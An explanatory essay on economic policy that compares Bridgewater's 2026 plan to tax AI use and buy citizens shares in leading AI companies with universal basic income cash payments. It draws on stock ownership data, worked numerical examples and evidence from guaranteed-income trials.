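# Shares or Cash: Bridgewater's 2026 Proposal for Public Ownership of AI Companies Compared with Universal Basic Income

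## Income from work, income from ownership and two ways to share AI's gains

Bridgewater Associates, an American hedge fund, wants the US government to tax the use of artificial intelligence (AI), use the money to buy shares in the leading AI companies, and give those shares to citizens. Others who worry that AI will enrich owners at the expense of workers would rather hand out cash. The best-known version is a universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to every person or adult, with no work requirement or means test. According to Hogg (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI firms to Fund Universal Income*, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, wrote in 2026 that a UBI could become necessary if AI permanently reduces the demand for labor, and suggested funding it by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the capital gains tax. Hedgeweek's October 2026 summary of the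 Bridgewater plan, *Bridgewater calls for AI tax and public ownership to spread benefits*, reports that the firm prefers shares because they give people a bigger part in the economy and give politicians less say over the benefits.

Bridgewater is a private investment firm that manages more than $100 billion, mainly for large institutions, according to Hedgeweek. Ray Dalio founded the firm, which the author's note to an extract from Dalio (2025) called the world's largest hedge fund. Its current leaders include chief executive Nir Bar Dea and co-chief investment officer Greg Jensen, who both put their names to the AI plan.

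### The labor share and the capital share

Economists divide a country's income into a labor share and a capital share. The labor share is income from work, which includes wages, benefits and an estimate of what the self-employed earn from their labor. The capital share is the rest, which goes to the owners of businesses, machines, land and intellectual property.

Statisticians have to estimate how much of self-employed people's income comes from labor because their earnings combine pay for work with a return on what they own. A plumber who works alone, for example, earns something for the labor and something for the van and tools. The categories apply to income rather than to people, so a retired teacher whose pension fund owns shares lives partly on capital income, while an AI engineer's million-dollar salary counts toward the labor share.

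A little arithmetic makes the labor share easier to think about. It equals total pay divided by total income, and dividing both of those by the number of workers gives

labor share = average pay per worker ÷ average income produced per worker.

The labor share therefore falls whenever production per worker grows faster than pay per worker. Pay can be rising the whole time.

### How automation can push the labor share down

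Economists usually study automation task by task instead of job by job, an approach that Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo did much to develop. In an invented example, an insurer spends $100 handling each claim, $80 on a clerk's time and $20 on the office and its computers. The clerk reads the file, checks it against the policy, decides what to pay and telephones the customer. Reading and checking take up $40 of the clerk's time. If the insurer switches to an AI system that does both for $10, handling a claim costs $70, and the clerk's share of the cost falls from 80% to about 57%.

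This direct effect always works against labor within the task a machine has taken over. The $10 goes to the AI company, which pays some of it to its staff as wages and much of it to the owners of chips, data centers and the company itself.

Where the saved $30 goes depends on competition. If the insurer faces no rivals, it can keep charging customers as though a claim still cost $100, and the $30 becomes profit. If rivals force prices down, customers keep the $30 and spend it on something else, which pays wages and profits in other industries. Cheaper claims handling might also bring the office more business, although the volume would have to double for its clerks to earn as much in total as before.

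AI can also create new work, such as reviewing the AI system's doubtful decisions, hearing appeals and looking for new kinds of fraud. When people do this work better than machines, it raises the labor share again. Acemoglu and Restrepo treat the balance between tasks lost and tasks gained as the main thing to watch over the long run.

Wages and profits then adjust across the whole economy. Clerks who lose their jobs look for other work, which holds down pay in the occupations they enter. But people in a richer economy also buy more of what machines still cannot do, which raises pay for that work. High profits attract new AI suppliers, whose competition lowers AI prices and profits unless a few companies control the chips or the best models.

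This reasoning gives the conditions under which labor's share of income would fall, but it cannot establish that AI will cause a fall, and economists disagree about whether a shift has already started. In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) address this problem by working through several long-term scenarios that combine faster productivity growth, greater income inequality, job displacement and a higher capital share in different ways. They consider the nature, timing and size of the changes highly uncertain, so they see particular value in policies that hold up across scenarios.

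### An economy that grows from 100 to 130

Suppose a country's total income is 100, of which 60 goes to labor and 40 to profits, which here means all income from capital. AI raises the total to 130, and labor's share falls from 60% to 50%.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total income | 100 | 130 | +30% |
| Wages | 60 | 65 | +8.3% |
| Profits | 40 | 65 | +62.5% |
| Labor share | 60% | 50% | −10 points |

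Suppose the country has 100 households that all do the same amount of work, and each unit of income is $100,000. A household that owns no shares earned $60,000 before and earns $65,000 now, so it is $5,000 better off without any policy.

If labor had kept its 60% share, the same household would be earning $78,000, so the shift toward capital costs it $13,000 a year. That assumes the economy would have reached 130 anyway. If the growth came from the automation that lowered labor's share, the household would otherwise be earning $60,000, and it is $5,000 better off. Much of the disagreement over how much AI "takes" from workers comes from people using different baselines.

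Equal work for everyone is also a generous assumption. Total wages of 65 could equally come from ninety households earning about $72,000 each and ten earning nothing. Wages would then have risen for the country as a whole but not for those ten households.

### Who owns shares in the United States

In the example, profits rise by 25 and wages by 5, so it matters a great deal who receives the profits. In the second quarter of 2026, the richest 1% of US households held 50.9% of all corporate equities and mutual fund shares, the poorest half held 0.6%, and everyone in between held the remaining 48.5%, according to estimates from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, cited in International Business Times' *Wall Street Is Trading Near Record Highs* (2026).

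*The Richest 1% of Americans Own 88 Times More Stock* (Duprey, 2026) gave the same data in dollars. The top 1% held $32.89 trillion in shares, while the whole bottom half held $374 billion. The richest 0.1% alone held $16.15 trillion. Shares are much more unequally spread than wealth in general. The top 1% has about 14 times the total net worth of the bottom half, but about 88 times as much in shares.

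If the extra profits in the 100-household country followed these American proportions, the richest household would receive about $1.27 million of the additional $2.5 million, and the poorest fifty would receive $300 each. A rising capital share tends to widen inequality because the extra income goes to households in proportion to their holdings, and half the population holds almost nothing.

The real effect would probably be less extreme. The Fed's category covers both privately held and listed companies, but it leaves out shares in workplace pension plans, which the Fed counts separately as pension entitlements. Those entitlements matter most to households in the middle. Some capital income also comes from housing, and far more families own a home than a business.

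The figure for the bottom half is imprecise. In the Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026), last updated in June, the bottom half held 1.1% in the first quarter. Poorer Americans are unlikely to have lost nearly half of their share of the market in three months, so the gap between the June and September releases probably reflects how rough the estimates are at the bottom. On either estimate, the poorest half owns around 1% of the market.

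Stock ownership looks more widespread when measured by the number of owners rather than by dollars held. In the Fed's 2022 household survey, about 58% of Americans owned some stock, including through retirement accounts, though 24/7 Wall St.'s *58% of Americans Own Stocks* (2026) put the typical holding in the bottom half at $12,600. Far fewer families, 19.0% in the 2025 survey, held shares of individual companies outside funds and retirement accounts. Beren's *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly, 19.0% in 2025* (2026) reported that this share was down from three years earlier and that the typical holding was $30,000.

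Income inequality can fall in some years even when ownership is lopsided. The Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (2026) found that median family income rose 7% after inflation between the 2022 and 2025 surveys while the mean fell 6%, and that income inequality decreased slightly. Wealth has recently become more concentrated. The top 1% held 32.5% of national net worth in the second quarter of 2026, which Duprey noted was 1.4 percentage points more than a year earlier.

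### What a household without shares gets from cash or from shares

If the government taxes profits at 20% and companies earn as much as before, the tax raises $1.3 million a year. Split equally among 100 households, that provides a small UBI of $13,000 each. The household in the earlier example, which earns $65,000, then has $78,000, the same as it would have earned had the labor share stayed at 60%.

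Under direct ownership, each citizen holds shares in their own name. Suppose the 100 households split a 20% stake in all companies equally. Each household's portion of the profits is again $13,000. If companies paid out all their profits, each household would have the same $78,000 as under the cash plan.

Companies normally keep some of their profit to invest, however, and this is where the two plans come apart.

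| Case | Cash income in the year | Profit kept in the companies on the household's behalf |
|---|---|---|
| No policy | $65,000 | none |
| Equal cash payment from a 20% tax on profits | $78,000 | none |
| Equal shareholding of 20%, companies pay out all profit | $78,000 | none |
| Equal shareholding of 20%, companies pay out half | $71,500 | $6,500 |

In the last row, the household has $6,500 less to spend than under the cash plan. In exchange, the companies invest that money, and if they invest well, the shares become more valuable. A family behind on its rent and a family with savings could reasonably prefer different options.

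The household can also sell its stake. If investors value companies at twenty times annual profit, the stake is worth $260,000. Once the household has sold it and spent the money, its income returns to $65,000 a year, while a neighbor on the cash plan still receives a $13,000 payment every year for as long as the law provides it.

A fall in profits hurts households under either plan. If profits fall from 65 back to 40, the same 20% tax pays each household only $8,000, and each shareholder's part of the profits is also $8,000, probably with a lower share price. A legislature can keep the cash payment at $13,000 by borrowing or raising the tax rate, but it can cut the payment just as easily.

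The example favors shares in one respect, because it assumes that households already hold the 20% stake. A government that had to buy the stake out of yearly tax revenue would build it up slowly, so the dividends would be small at first.

### Funds, savings and tokens

A public wealth fund falls between the two plans. The state owns the fund, which holds shares for the whole population and may pay a dividend. Citizens benefit as a group, but individuals have no shares to sell, and the fund's managers or the government cast the shareholder votes. If such a fund held the 20% stake in the example, it might pay a household the full $13,000, or nothing for years while it reinvested its income.

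American proposals for such funds differ on how the fund would get its shares and use them. *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, from Senator Bernie Sanders' office, calls for a one-time 50% tax that large AI companies would pay in stock. The government would use its votes and board seats to block harmful decisions. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" in April 2026. In the version Fortune (2026) described, companies would voluntarily donate a small stake, which some industry sources guessed would be between 1% and 5%.

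People can also acquire capital without the state giving them shares. Gelbwaser, Kaplan and Lichtinger (2025), in *Addressing AI-Induced Labor Market Risks Through Enhanced Individual Capital Income*, suggested helping households save and invest more of their own money, as a complement to other policies. They expected this to be most useful in countries with low household savings, limited social protection and aging populations. But a household with no money left at the end of the month has nothing to invest, though it could still receive an equal gift of shares.

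Bridgewater's tax also differs from the one in the example because it would fall on the use of AI instead of on profits. Suppliers measure use in tokens, which are units of text or other data, often parts of words, and AI companies typically quote a price per million tokens. At an illustrative price of $5 per million, a request that uses 20,000 tokens costs ten cents, and a 10% tax would add a cent. An AI company that is losing money would owe nothing under a tax on profits, but it would owe a tax on use from its first request, and it may pass that tax on to its customers. The government could instead charge a fixed amount per token. If the price of AI then fell by half, the tax on each request would stay the same, whereas a percentage tax would also fall by half.

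## What Bridgewater proposed and why it preferred shares to cash

Bridgewater argued for government action on AI in a paper dated August 4, 2026, two months before the press took up the idea of a tax. Jensen and Bar Dea wrote the paper, "Our Thoughts on What Is Likely the Most Important Policy Decision of Our Lifetime", with their colleagues Danny DeBois and Alexa Rozario. They called for immediate action to reduce the risks of "widespread societal disruption and catastrophic safety accidents", which they thought could keep AI from reaching its full potential.

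### From research notes to talks in Washington

Bridgewater's *Artificial Intelligence* page collects the firm's writing on how AI affects the economy, going back to a November 2023 article in which Jensen and two colleagues asked what would happen once machines could do mental work at no extra cost per task. In January 2026, Jensen, DeBois and Adam Zimbler predicted that heavy spending on AI equipment and buildings would do a lot to support American growth.

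On July 27, Jensen and Bridgewater's other two chief investment officers, Bob Prince and Karen Karniol-Tambour, told clients that regulation had a crucial role in preventing harm, Reuters reported. But they thought it could also unsettle the AI investment boom by lowering returns or making the long term harder to predict. On a quarterly call the next day, excerpted in Bridgewater's *A Critical Time for AI* (2026), Jensen said that more capable models bring greater safety risks, which strengthen the case for regulation.

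The paper came out a week later. On August 27 Jensen and Bar Dea discussed the same subjects in a recorded conversation with their colleague Jim Haskel, covering regulation, the chance of a major safety incident and how to prepare for workers losing jobs to AI. Bridgewater reposted the conversation on September 8 and the paper on September 9.

The New York Post reported on October 5 that Bridgewater had talked informally with policymakers from both parties in Washington about the proposed tax and shares, according to HedgeCo.Net's *Bridgewater Pitched Policymakers on an AI "Token Tax"* (2026), a trade news article of October 6. Hedgeweek also summarized the Post's story the same day. HedgeCo.Net described the firm as having moved from research to lobbying, but neither it nor Hedgeweek named any participants in the talks or a bill that would enact the plan.

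Both trade articles attribute the proposals to a recent paper by Jensen, Bar Dea and other senior executives. Neither gives its title, but it is very probably the August 4 paper, which has the same authors and also calls for immediate action. Because both articles follow the Post, they count as a single source on the details of the plan.

### The tax, the share purchases and the other uses of the money

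The plan starts with a 35% tax on AI use, which would pay for the citizens' shares. Bridgewater estimates that the tax could raise as much as $600 billion by 2030, according to Hedgeweek. That figure could be the revenue for 2030 alone or the total up to then.

Buying shares is gentler on existing owners than Senator Sanders' one-time tax in stock, because the owners are paid for what they give up.

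The effect of a purchase also depends on who sells the shares. Suppose an AI company has a billion shares worth $1,000 each, and the government spends $50 billion on them. If it buys from existing investors, citizens get 5% of the company, the sellers get the $50 billion, and the company gets nothing. If the company issues 50 million new shares instead, citizens get slightly less, about 4.8%, because the total number of shares has grown, but the company gets $50 billion for chips and data centers.

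HedgeCo.Net reports that critics asked whether such purchases would amount to further public support for the industry. The concern is clearest with newly issued shares, because buying them would give the companies cash, and Jensen had said in the July call that AI labs would soon face a "looming crunch for capital". But some of that money may have come from the companies themselves. If they paid the whole tax out of their profits and the government spent all of it on new shares, they would get their cash back and only the ownership would change, much as if they had paid the tax in stock. If they raised their prices to cover the tax instead, their customers would be paying for the citizens' shares, and the companies would gain overall.

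However, the government might not spend all the revenue on shares. Bridgewater argues that work done by AI should not have a tax advantage over work done by people, and Hedgeweek reports that the money could also go toward lower taxes on workers and support for people displaced by automation.

The advantage Bridgewater has in mind comes largely from payroll taxes, which American employers owe on wages but not on payments for AI. The employer and the employee each pay 7.65% of most wages to fund Social Security and Medicare, so together they pay $7,650 on a $50,000 salary. If the employer instead pays $20,000 for an AI service that does the same work, neither owes payroll tax. A 35% token tax would add $7,000 to the price of the service, nearly as much as the payroll taxes on the salary.

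The near match depends on the price I chose for the AI service, though, and prices for AI tend to fall.

At $5,000 for the same work, the token tax would be only $1,750. The comparison also leaves out the worker's income tax, the AI company's corporate tax, and the payroll taxes on its staff. Whether a 35% tax would remove an advantage or create a penalty depends on which of these taxes the comparison includes.

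The three uses draw on the same money but help different people. A payroll tax cut helps only people who still have jobs. Support for displaced workers quickly reaches people who have just lost theirs, while shares go to everyone and pay off slowly. If $40 of every $100 in revenue went to tax cuts and $30 to displaced workers, the citizens' stake would grow less than a third as fast as the headline plan implies. Neither Hedgeweek nor HedgeCo.Net gives a split.

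Bridgewater objects to UBI's use of cash as the main way to give the whole population a part in AI's gains. The firm leaves room for paying people who need help, since support for displaced workers would presumably include cash.

Bridgewater proposed the tax as part of a longer program. It also wants extra scrutiny of companies that control more than about 5% of US or global AI computing capacity, and regular government interviews with AI lab employees about safety.

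### A stake that grows with AI

According to Hedgeweek, Jensen's first reason for preferring shares is that they offer "a greater degree of economic participation" than cash from the government. A shareholder's income rises with the company's profits, without anyone having to vote for an increase.

Suppose a citizen's shares earn $500 in profit this year, and profits then grow by 20% a year for a decade. By the end, the shares would earn about $3,100 a year, while a $500 cash payment that kept pace with 2.5% inflation would have reached $640. Congress could raise the payment further, but it would have to find the money and agree to spend it, probably when many other groups were asking for help.

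Shares could also insure people against losing income to AI. In the invented example below, a worker faces two equally likely futures, and shares and cash are each worth $5,000 a year on average.

| | AI changes little | AI replaces much human work |
|---|---|---|
| Wages alone | $60,000 | $45,000 |
| Wages plus a fixed $5,000 payment | $65,000 | $50,000 |
| Wages plus income from AI shares | $61,000 | $54,000 |

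The fixed payment leaves the worker $15,000 poorer in the bad future than in the good one. The shares reduce that difference to $7,000 because they earn $9,000 in the bad future and $1,000 in the good one. This insurance is worth having even if nobody knows which future is coming. This is probably the best economic argument for the plan, because it explains why people should own AI companies in particular.

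The shares work as insurance only if the companies that citizens own profit when workers lose out. In the July call, Jensen listed cheaper competing models, regulation and slow adoption among the threats to the leading labs' revenue. If an insurer replaces its clerks with a cheap model that anyone can download, the savings go to the insurer or its customers. The clerk loses a salary and may see the AI shares fall in the same year. A stake in the whole stock market would cover more of these cases, though it would rise less if a few AI companies captured most of the gains.

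Investors already pay more for shares in companies they expect to grow, so a government that bought at the market price would pay for that growth in advance. Citizens would earn an unusually high return only if AI companies did better than investors expected.

Jensen and Bar Dea have warned that AI's effects will become much harder to deal with once businesses and society depend on it. Applied to share purchases, this warning favors buying early, before the companies become more valuable. But Jensen also wrote in September 2024 that the AI bubble was still to come. If that was right, a government that bought heavily near the top would be giving citizens shares that were about to lose much of their value. Spreading the purchases over many years would lower this risk, but citizens would have a smaller stake early on.

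The plan might also affect share prices. Government buying would tend to raise them, while the tax and extra oversight would tend to lower them if investors expected lower profits. Bridgewater's chief investment officers had warned in their July note that regulation could reduce the return on capital.

### Ownership and the power of politicians

Participation can mean more than a rising income, because shareholders can usually vote on company directors, leave their shares to their children and borrow against them. People who receive a monthly payment can't do any of this with future payments. The poorest half of American households owns around 1% of the stock market, so an equal gift of shares would give tens of millions of people a kind of wealth they have barely had before.

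Jensen also prefers shares because they would leave politicians less power over how and when people receive their benefits. Each new Congress can cut a UBI, delay it, attach conditions to it or raise it shortly before an election. People who depend on the payment have to worry about every change of government, and politicians can use that worry to win votes.

Shares in a citizen's own name are private property. The company's directors decide when to pay a dividend, and a retired bus driver gets the same amount per share as a pension fund. To take the benefit away, Congress would have to seize the shares or put a special tax on them, which people would notice and other investors might find alarming. Congress could end a cash program much more quietly by letting the payment fall behind inflation.

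The argument is strongest for shares that people already hold. Congress would still set the tax, choose what to buy and decide each year whether to keep buying.

### Decisions the plan leaves open

The press accounts describe the plan in a few sentences and don't mention choices that would determine much of its effect, such as which companies count as "leading AI companies". The phrase could cover developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, chipmakers such as Nvidia, and firms such as Microsoft and Alphabet that rent out computing power. Shares in Alphabet, which owns Google, would also give citizens a stake in a very large advertising business. Companies would have good reason to lobby whoever drew up the list, because inclusion would bring them a large, reliable buyer for their stock.

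It is also unclear from the accounts whether citizens could sell their shares. If they could, a person with an urgent bill could sell shares to pay it, but people with savings could buy them up until ownership was about as unequal as before. A ban on sales would make the shares worth little to anyone in urgent need, especially if the companies paid no dividends. A government could compromise by allowing sales after a certain number of years or above a certain age.

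Voting rights raise a similar problem. A single citizen's votes would have no noticeable effect, and most people would probably not use them. If a government agency voted on their behalf, politicians would regain some of the influence that Jensen wants to take from them. If nobody did, the existing owners would keep control even as the public's stake grew. Even a well-organized public might have little say at companies whose founders hold shares with extra votes, as at Alphabet and Meta.

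Hedgeweek describes the recipients as "ordinary Americans" in one place and "citizens" in another. Taken literally, "citizens" includes babies and excludes permanent residents, who also pay taxes and can lose their jobs to AI. Children make up a little over a fifth of the US population, so leaving them out would raise each adult's portion by more than a quarter. A couple with three children would then receive no more than a couple with none. People born after the purchases ended would get nothing unless the government reserved shares for them or bought more.

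### Bridgewater's own interests

Jensen and Bridgewater both have money at stake in how AI develops. *Gurú de inversiones lanza sombría advertencia sobre auge de la IA* (2026), from the Peruvian newspaper Gestión, describes Jensen as one of the first investors in OpenAI and Anthropic, whose shares the government might well buy under the proposal. McIntyre's *Chief Of World's Largest Hedge Fund Says AI Could Kill People* (2026) also notes Jensen's support for the two companies, and reports Jensen's view that Bridgewater is making huge investments in AI and may use it more than any other financial firm.

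In July 2024 Bridgewater launched a fund that relies mainly on machine learning to decide what to buy and sell, with Jensen in charge and almost $2 billion from more than half a dozen clients, according to Fortune (2024). The firm also has a dedicated group, AIA Labs, that uses AI to seek returns in the markets.

According to HedgeCo.Net, observers quoted by the Post pointed out that Bridgewater's AI investments could benefit if adoption of AI were smoother and less contested. A public that owns AI shares might be less likely to support strict limits on AI companies, and government purchases could raise the price of shares that Bridgewater or Jensen already held.

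Bridgewater has acknowledged that it would be subject to the taxes and rules it recommends. This fairly answers the suspicion that it wants burdens only for others, but does not settle whether it would gain overall. For an investor with $1 billion in AI shares and a yearly AI bill of $20 million, a 35% tax would cost at most $7 million a year, while a 1% rise or fall in the shares would mean a gain or loss of $10 million. The plan's effect on share prices could therefore easily matter more to this investor than the tax.

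How much tax Bridgewater would pay also depends on whether the tax covers AI that companies build themselves, a detail missing from the press accounts. The firm trains some of its own models. In August 2026 its researchers described one that turns questions in everyday language into database queries at a fraction of the cost of leading general-purpose models. If the tax applied only to AI bought from outside suppliers, a firm that builds its own could avoid part of it.

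Outsiders cannot easily tell where the firm's interests lie. Bridgewater's *Important Disclosures and Other Information* warns that the firm's investments will often differ from the conclusions in its research, and a hedge fund can bet on prices falling as well as rising. Some of its advice also seems to run against the interests of an AI investor. A 35% tax would make AI more expensive to use, and McIntyre reports that Jensen has told Bloomberg that AI could wipe out humanity and that the government may need to slow its development. An investor who cared only about the value of AI shares could more simply ask Washington for the purchases without the tax.

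## The case for recurring cash payments

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, is the most prominent technology leader now calling for cash payments. On September 29, 2026, he told reporters outside the White House that AI and robots would most likely bring an "age of abundance", in which everyone would receive what he calls a universal high income instead of a basic income (Stanciuc, 2026, *"AI, or SI, pardon me" will give you better healthcare*). He added that everyone could then have better medical care than he gets today. When a reporter objected, "Not if they haven't got a job," Musk replied that jobs had always changed.

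Musk was already using the phrase "universal high income" in November 2023 (McGlauflin and Abrams, 2023, *Elon Musk says AI will remove need for jobs*). The income would be "high" largely because goods and services would be cheap. According to Semafor's *Elon Musk wants to give everyone "universal high income"*, robots and AI would produce so much that costs would fall until everyone could afford a good life.

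The idea came closest to a policy in April 2026, when Musk posted on X that federal checks were "the best way to deal with unemployment caused by AI", as The Washington Times (2026) reported. In the two-sentence post, he didn't specify an amount or a tax to pay for the checks. He said they would not cause inflation, because AI and robots would increase the supply of goods far more than the checks increased the supply of money.

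That works in theory if output grows enough before the checks go out. Suppose the checks raise total spending from 100 to 120 while output rises from 100 to 130. Average prices then fall by about 8%. If output has only reached 110 when the checks go out, prices rise by about 9%. Robots also can't make more land in a popular city center, so rents could climb while furniture prices fell. Karl Widerquist, a philosopher who has argued for basic income for decades, called Musk's prediction possible but "naïve, oversimplified, wishful thinking" in *What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic Income*. Much of the problem disappears if taxes pay for the checks, because taxpayers then have less to spend.

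Dario Amodei also thinks a UBI may be needed, but he would try other measures first. His essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* starts with better statistics and incentives for employers to keep their staff, and it names "universal capital accounts" as another option beside UBI. Anthropic's page of the same title presents the company's own framework, which ties each response to the unemployment rate. At about 5%, Anthropic would widen access to existing investment accounts, and at 10% it would expand unemployment insurance. It lists basic income, wealth funds and equity sharing as options only if unemployment reaches unprecedented levels, and says it is less sure of the right answers in that case.

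Other AI executives promise broad benefits from AI, but not money that people could use to pay rent. Arab News groups Musk with Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who expects "radical abundance" with fairly distributed gains, and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI, who wants a "universal basic provision" of access to powerful AI systems.

### Altman's turn toward ownership

Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, called for a UBI trial in 2016 and later raised $60 million for one, including $14 million of his own money, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Cash Transfers to 3,000 Low-Income Participants Over Three Years*. Quartz's *AI is coming for our jobs* reported that he was still "kind of excited" about the idea in July 2025.

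On April 30, 2026, Altman told Nicholas Thompson, chief executive of The Atlantic, that he no longer believed in UBI as much as he once had. A fixed cash payment "does not get at what we're really going to need", he said, as quoted by Weeks in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net*. He now preferred "collective ownership", which could be "in compute or in equities or something else". Compute is the processing power that AI runs on. Altman has suggested giving each person a portion of it to use, sell or trade, partly because he worries that the rich will get most of AI if it becomes scarce and expensive.

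The Asia Business Daily reports that Altman still considered a fixed cash payment useful in some ways, but thought people would need a shared interest in the gains once AI upset the balance between labor and capital. In June he presented this view to Senator Sanders. *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking* (Cappelletti and Kim, 2026) reported that Altman wanted the public to hold equity in AI companies, though less than the 50% Sanders had proposed.

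Altman's reasons concern ownership, not the trial's findings, and they are a stronger argument against a fixed payment than against cash itself. A legislature could set the payment at, for example, 5% of national income per person, so that it grew with the economy without anyone needing to own shares. But a later legislature could change the formula.

The economist Nouriel Roubini, who was among the first to predict the 2008 financial crash, thinks AI will inevitably lead to either UBI or partial public ownership of big technology firms. In a July 2026 television interview described by Ma (2026) in *'Dr. Doom' Nouriel Roubini says we're headed for universal basic income*, he forecast that AI would raise economic growth to 6% a year by 2040 and 10% by 2050, while AI and robots replaced a large share of workers. He said the government could either tax the "winners" afterwards and distribute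 the money as UBI, or take over part of the big technology firms beforehand, which he called "some form of socialism".

An economy growing 10% a year doubles in a little over seven years, so even a modest tax could pay for large checks. But no country at the technological frontier has sustained that rate, and a plan that depends on growth in 2050 is little help to someone who loses a job in 2028.

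### What cash does for someone who has lost a wage

AI executives want basic income to sustain demand and keep politics stable, according to *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (Knight, 2026). Knight wrote the article for the Basic Income Earth Network, an international association of researchers and advocates.

Recurring cash payments give people who lose their jobs a known amount of money on a known date. Suppose an insurance clerk who earns $4,000 a month and pays $1,500 in rent loses the job in March. A $1,000 payment arrives in April, as it did in March, and the clerk doesn't have to apply for it or wait for a decision. The payment is well below the lost wage, but it helps cover the rent.

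If the clerk instead had $12,000 of AI shares, selling $1,500 worth a month would cover the rent for eight months. If the shares had lost half their value, they would last only four months, and the clerk would have none left when prices recovered. Layoffs and falling share prices often come together in recessions, so many people would have to sell when prices are low, whereas a cash payment does not depend on share prices.

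Cash is also easier to manage than shares. A new shareholder has to decide when to sell, keep records for the tax office and recognize a swindler who offers to buy the shares early. People who have never owned stock would be most likely to make mistakes.

An equal gift of shares would also lead to unequal results. Suppose two families each receive $5,000 in shares that return 7% a year. The family with savings keeps its shares for twenty years and has about $19,000. The other family needs to repair its car, so it sells its shares at once for $5,000. Recurring cash payments would not remove the first family's advantage, because that family could invest them, but the second family would receive another payment the next month.

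Some advocates want cash whether or not AI destroys jobs. Widerquist's 2013 book *Independence, Propertylessness, and Basic Income* argues that people are free only if they have enough to live on without serving someone else, which gives them the power to refuse bad work. On this view, the payment's size and regularity both matter. It has to cover living expenses, and a stake that a person can sell and lose doesn't give the same lasting power.

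Another argument for cash payments is that they support consumer demand. Robert Reich, a former US labor secretary quoted by Knight, thinks AI companies will realize that they need "a consuming public with enough income and wealth" to buy what AI produces. Cash suits this purpose well because people with little money tend to spend it quickly, whereas profits that a company reinvests do not give its shareholders cash to spend in local shops.

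The hardest challenge to universal payments comes from people who also favor cash but would send it only to those out of work. If five in a hundred adults lose their jobs, $10,000 a month provides $100 for each of the hundred or $2,000 for each of the five. Bunn and Muresiano (2026), in *Sam Altman, Mark Cuban and Elizabeth Warren are wrong*, argue for repairing the existing unemployment insurance system. They warn against a special fund for workers harmed by AI because Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal program for workers harmed by foreign trade, reached few of the people eligible for it. This was largely because it is hard to show that trade policy caused a particular layoff, and it is just as hard to show that AI did.

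This experience also supports a universal payment, because nobody has to prove they qualify for one. Unemployment insurance in most states runs out after about six months, usually excludes the self-employed and stops when a person takes a job. It is much better value than a universal payment when unemployment is low and people are out of work only briefly, but that advantage shrinks as more people stay out of work for years. Anthropic's framework orders the two policies in roughly this way.

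### The OpenResearch trial

The trial that Altman helped fund is the best American evidence on what people do with regular cash. From November 2020 to October 2023, two nonprofits gave $1,000 a month to 1,000 randomly chosen people in Texas and Illinois, while a control group of 2,000 received $50 a month. Participants were between 21 and 40, and their household income in 2019 averaged about $29,900, so the $1,000 payments raised it by around 40%. The Pathways to Work Evidence Clearinghouse, a US government review of employment research, rates the study "High" and notes that 58% of participants had a job at the start and 57% were parents.

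The September 2025 revision of *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports that labor market participation was 3.9 percentage points lower among recipients than in the control group. Recipients worked one to two hours a week less, and their partners reduced their hours by about as much. Excluding the payments, a recipient's own income was about $1,800 a year lower than it would otherwise have been. Hours and income each fell by around 5% or 6%.

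Household income from other sources fell by 29 cents for every dollar of the payments. Recipients got $950 a month more than the control group, which received $50, and this gives roughly the following budget.

| Change in a recipient household's yearly income, compared with the control group | |
|---|---|
| Extra payments | +$11,400 |
| Recipient's other income | −$1,800 |
| Other household members' income | −$1,500 |
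| Net gain | +$8,100 |

Households therefore kept about 71 cents of each dollar and saved little of it. Spending rose in every category, led by everyday goods and services. The Asia Business Daily lists food, housing and transportation among the main uses.

Some advocates had also hoped that $1,000 a month would let people hold out for a better job, train for a new one or start a business. Recipients' spells without a job lasted 0.8 months longer than the control group's average of 7.8 months. But their new jobs were no better, and the results rule out an average wage gain of more than 60 cents an hour. Recipients were more interested in starting businesses but no more likely to have started one. They spent the largest share of the time they gained on leisure. Their reported well-being rose in the first year and then returned to the control group's level, although the payments continued for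 two more years.

The revision raised the estimated effect on work. OpenResearch's *NBER Working Paper* page still gives the earlier estimates, a fall of 2.0 percentage points in participation and 1.3 to 1.4 hours a week. Vivalt and colleagues combine surveys with the earnings records that employers send to state unemployment agencies. Some effects are larger in the records, but they describe the overall response as moderate. It was larger than in two well-known studies of lottery winners and smaller than in a third.

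These results support a modest case for cash, which paid for necessities and gave people some time off but didn't change the course of their lives.

### Do the other pilots disagree?

American cities and charities have run many smaller trials. These are usually called "guaranteed income" because they pay selected groups rather than everyone. Two 2026 reviews of these trials reached opposite conclusions.

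In September, the Economic Security Project, an advocacy group that funded some of the early pilots, reviewed more than 40 pilots in *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026). It concluded that cash "strengthens" employment and that full-time work rose substantially among participants in nearly 60% of the programs. In February, Corinth and Mayhew had also studied the effect on employment in *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026), written for the American Enterprise Institute, a center-right think tank. They counted 122 pilots between 2017 and 2025, which paid $481 million to more than 40,000 people. In the 30 randomized trials that published employment results, the payments raised employment by 0.8 percentage points on average, but in the four largest, which had 55% of those trials' recipients, they lowered it by 3.2 points.

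Chance explains much of the contrast between large and small trials. Half of the 30 trials had 151 recipients or fewer. In groups of that size, with about half the people employed, chance alone can easily move the measured effect on employment by ten percentage points in either direction. The published results range from a fall of 19 points to a rise of 20. A simple average of them gives a trial with 100 recipients the same weight as one with 3,000.

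Another weakness is that the advocates' evidence mixes randomized trials with firsthand reports and studies without random assignment. Many pilots ran during the recovery from the pandemic, when employment was also rising among people who received no payments, so a rise among participants is weak evidence that the payments helped unless a comparable group did worse. Full-time work can also increase while the total number of people working falls.

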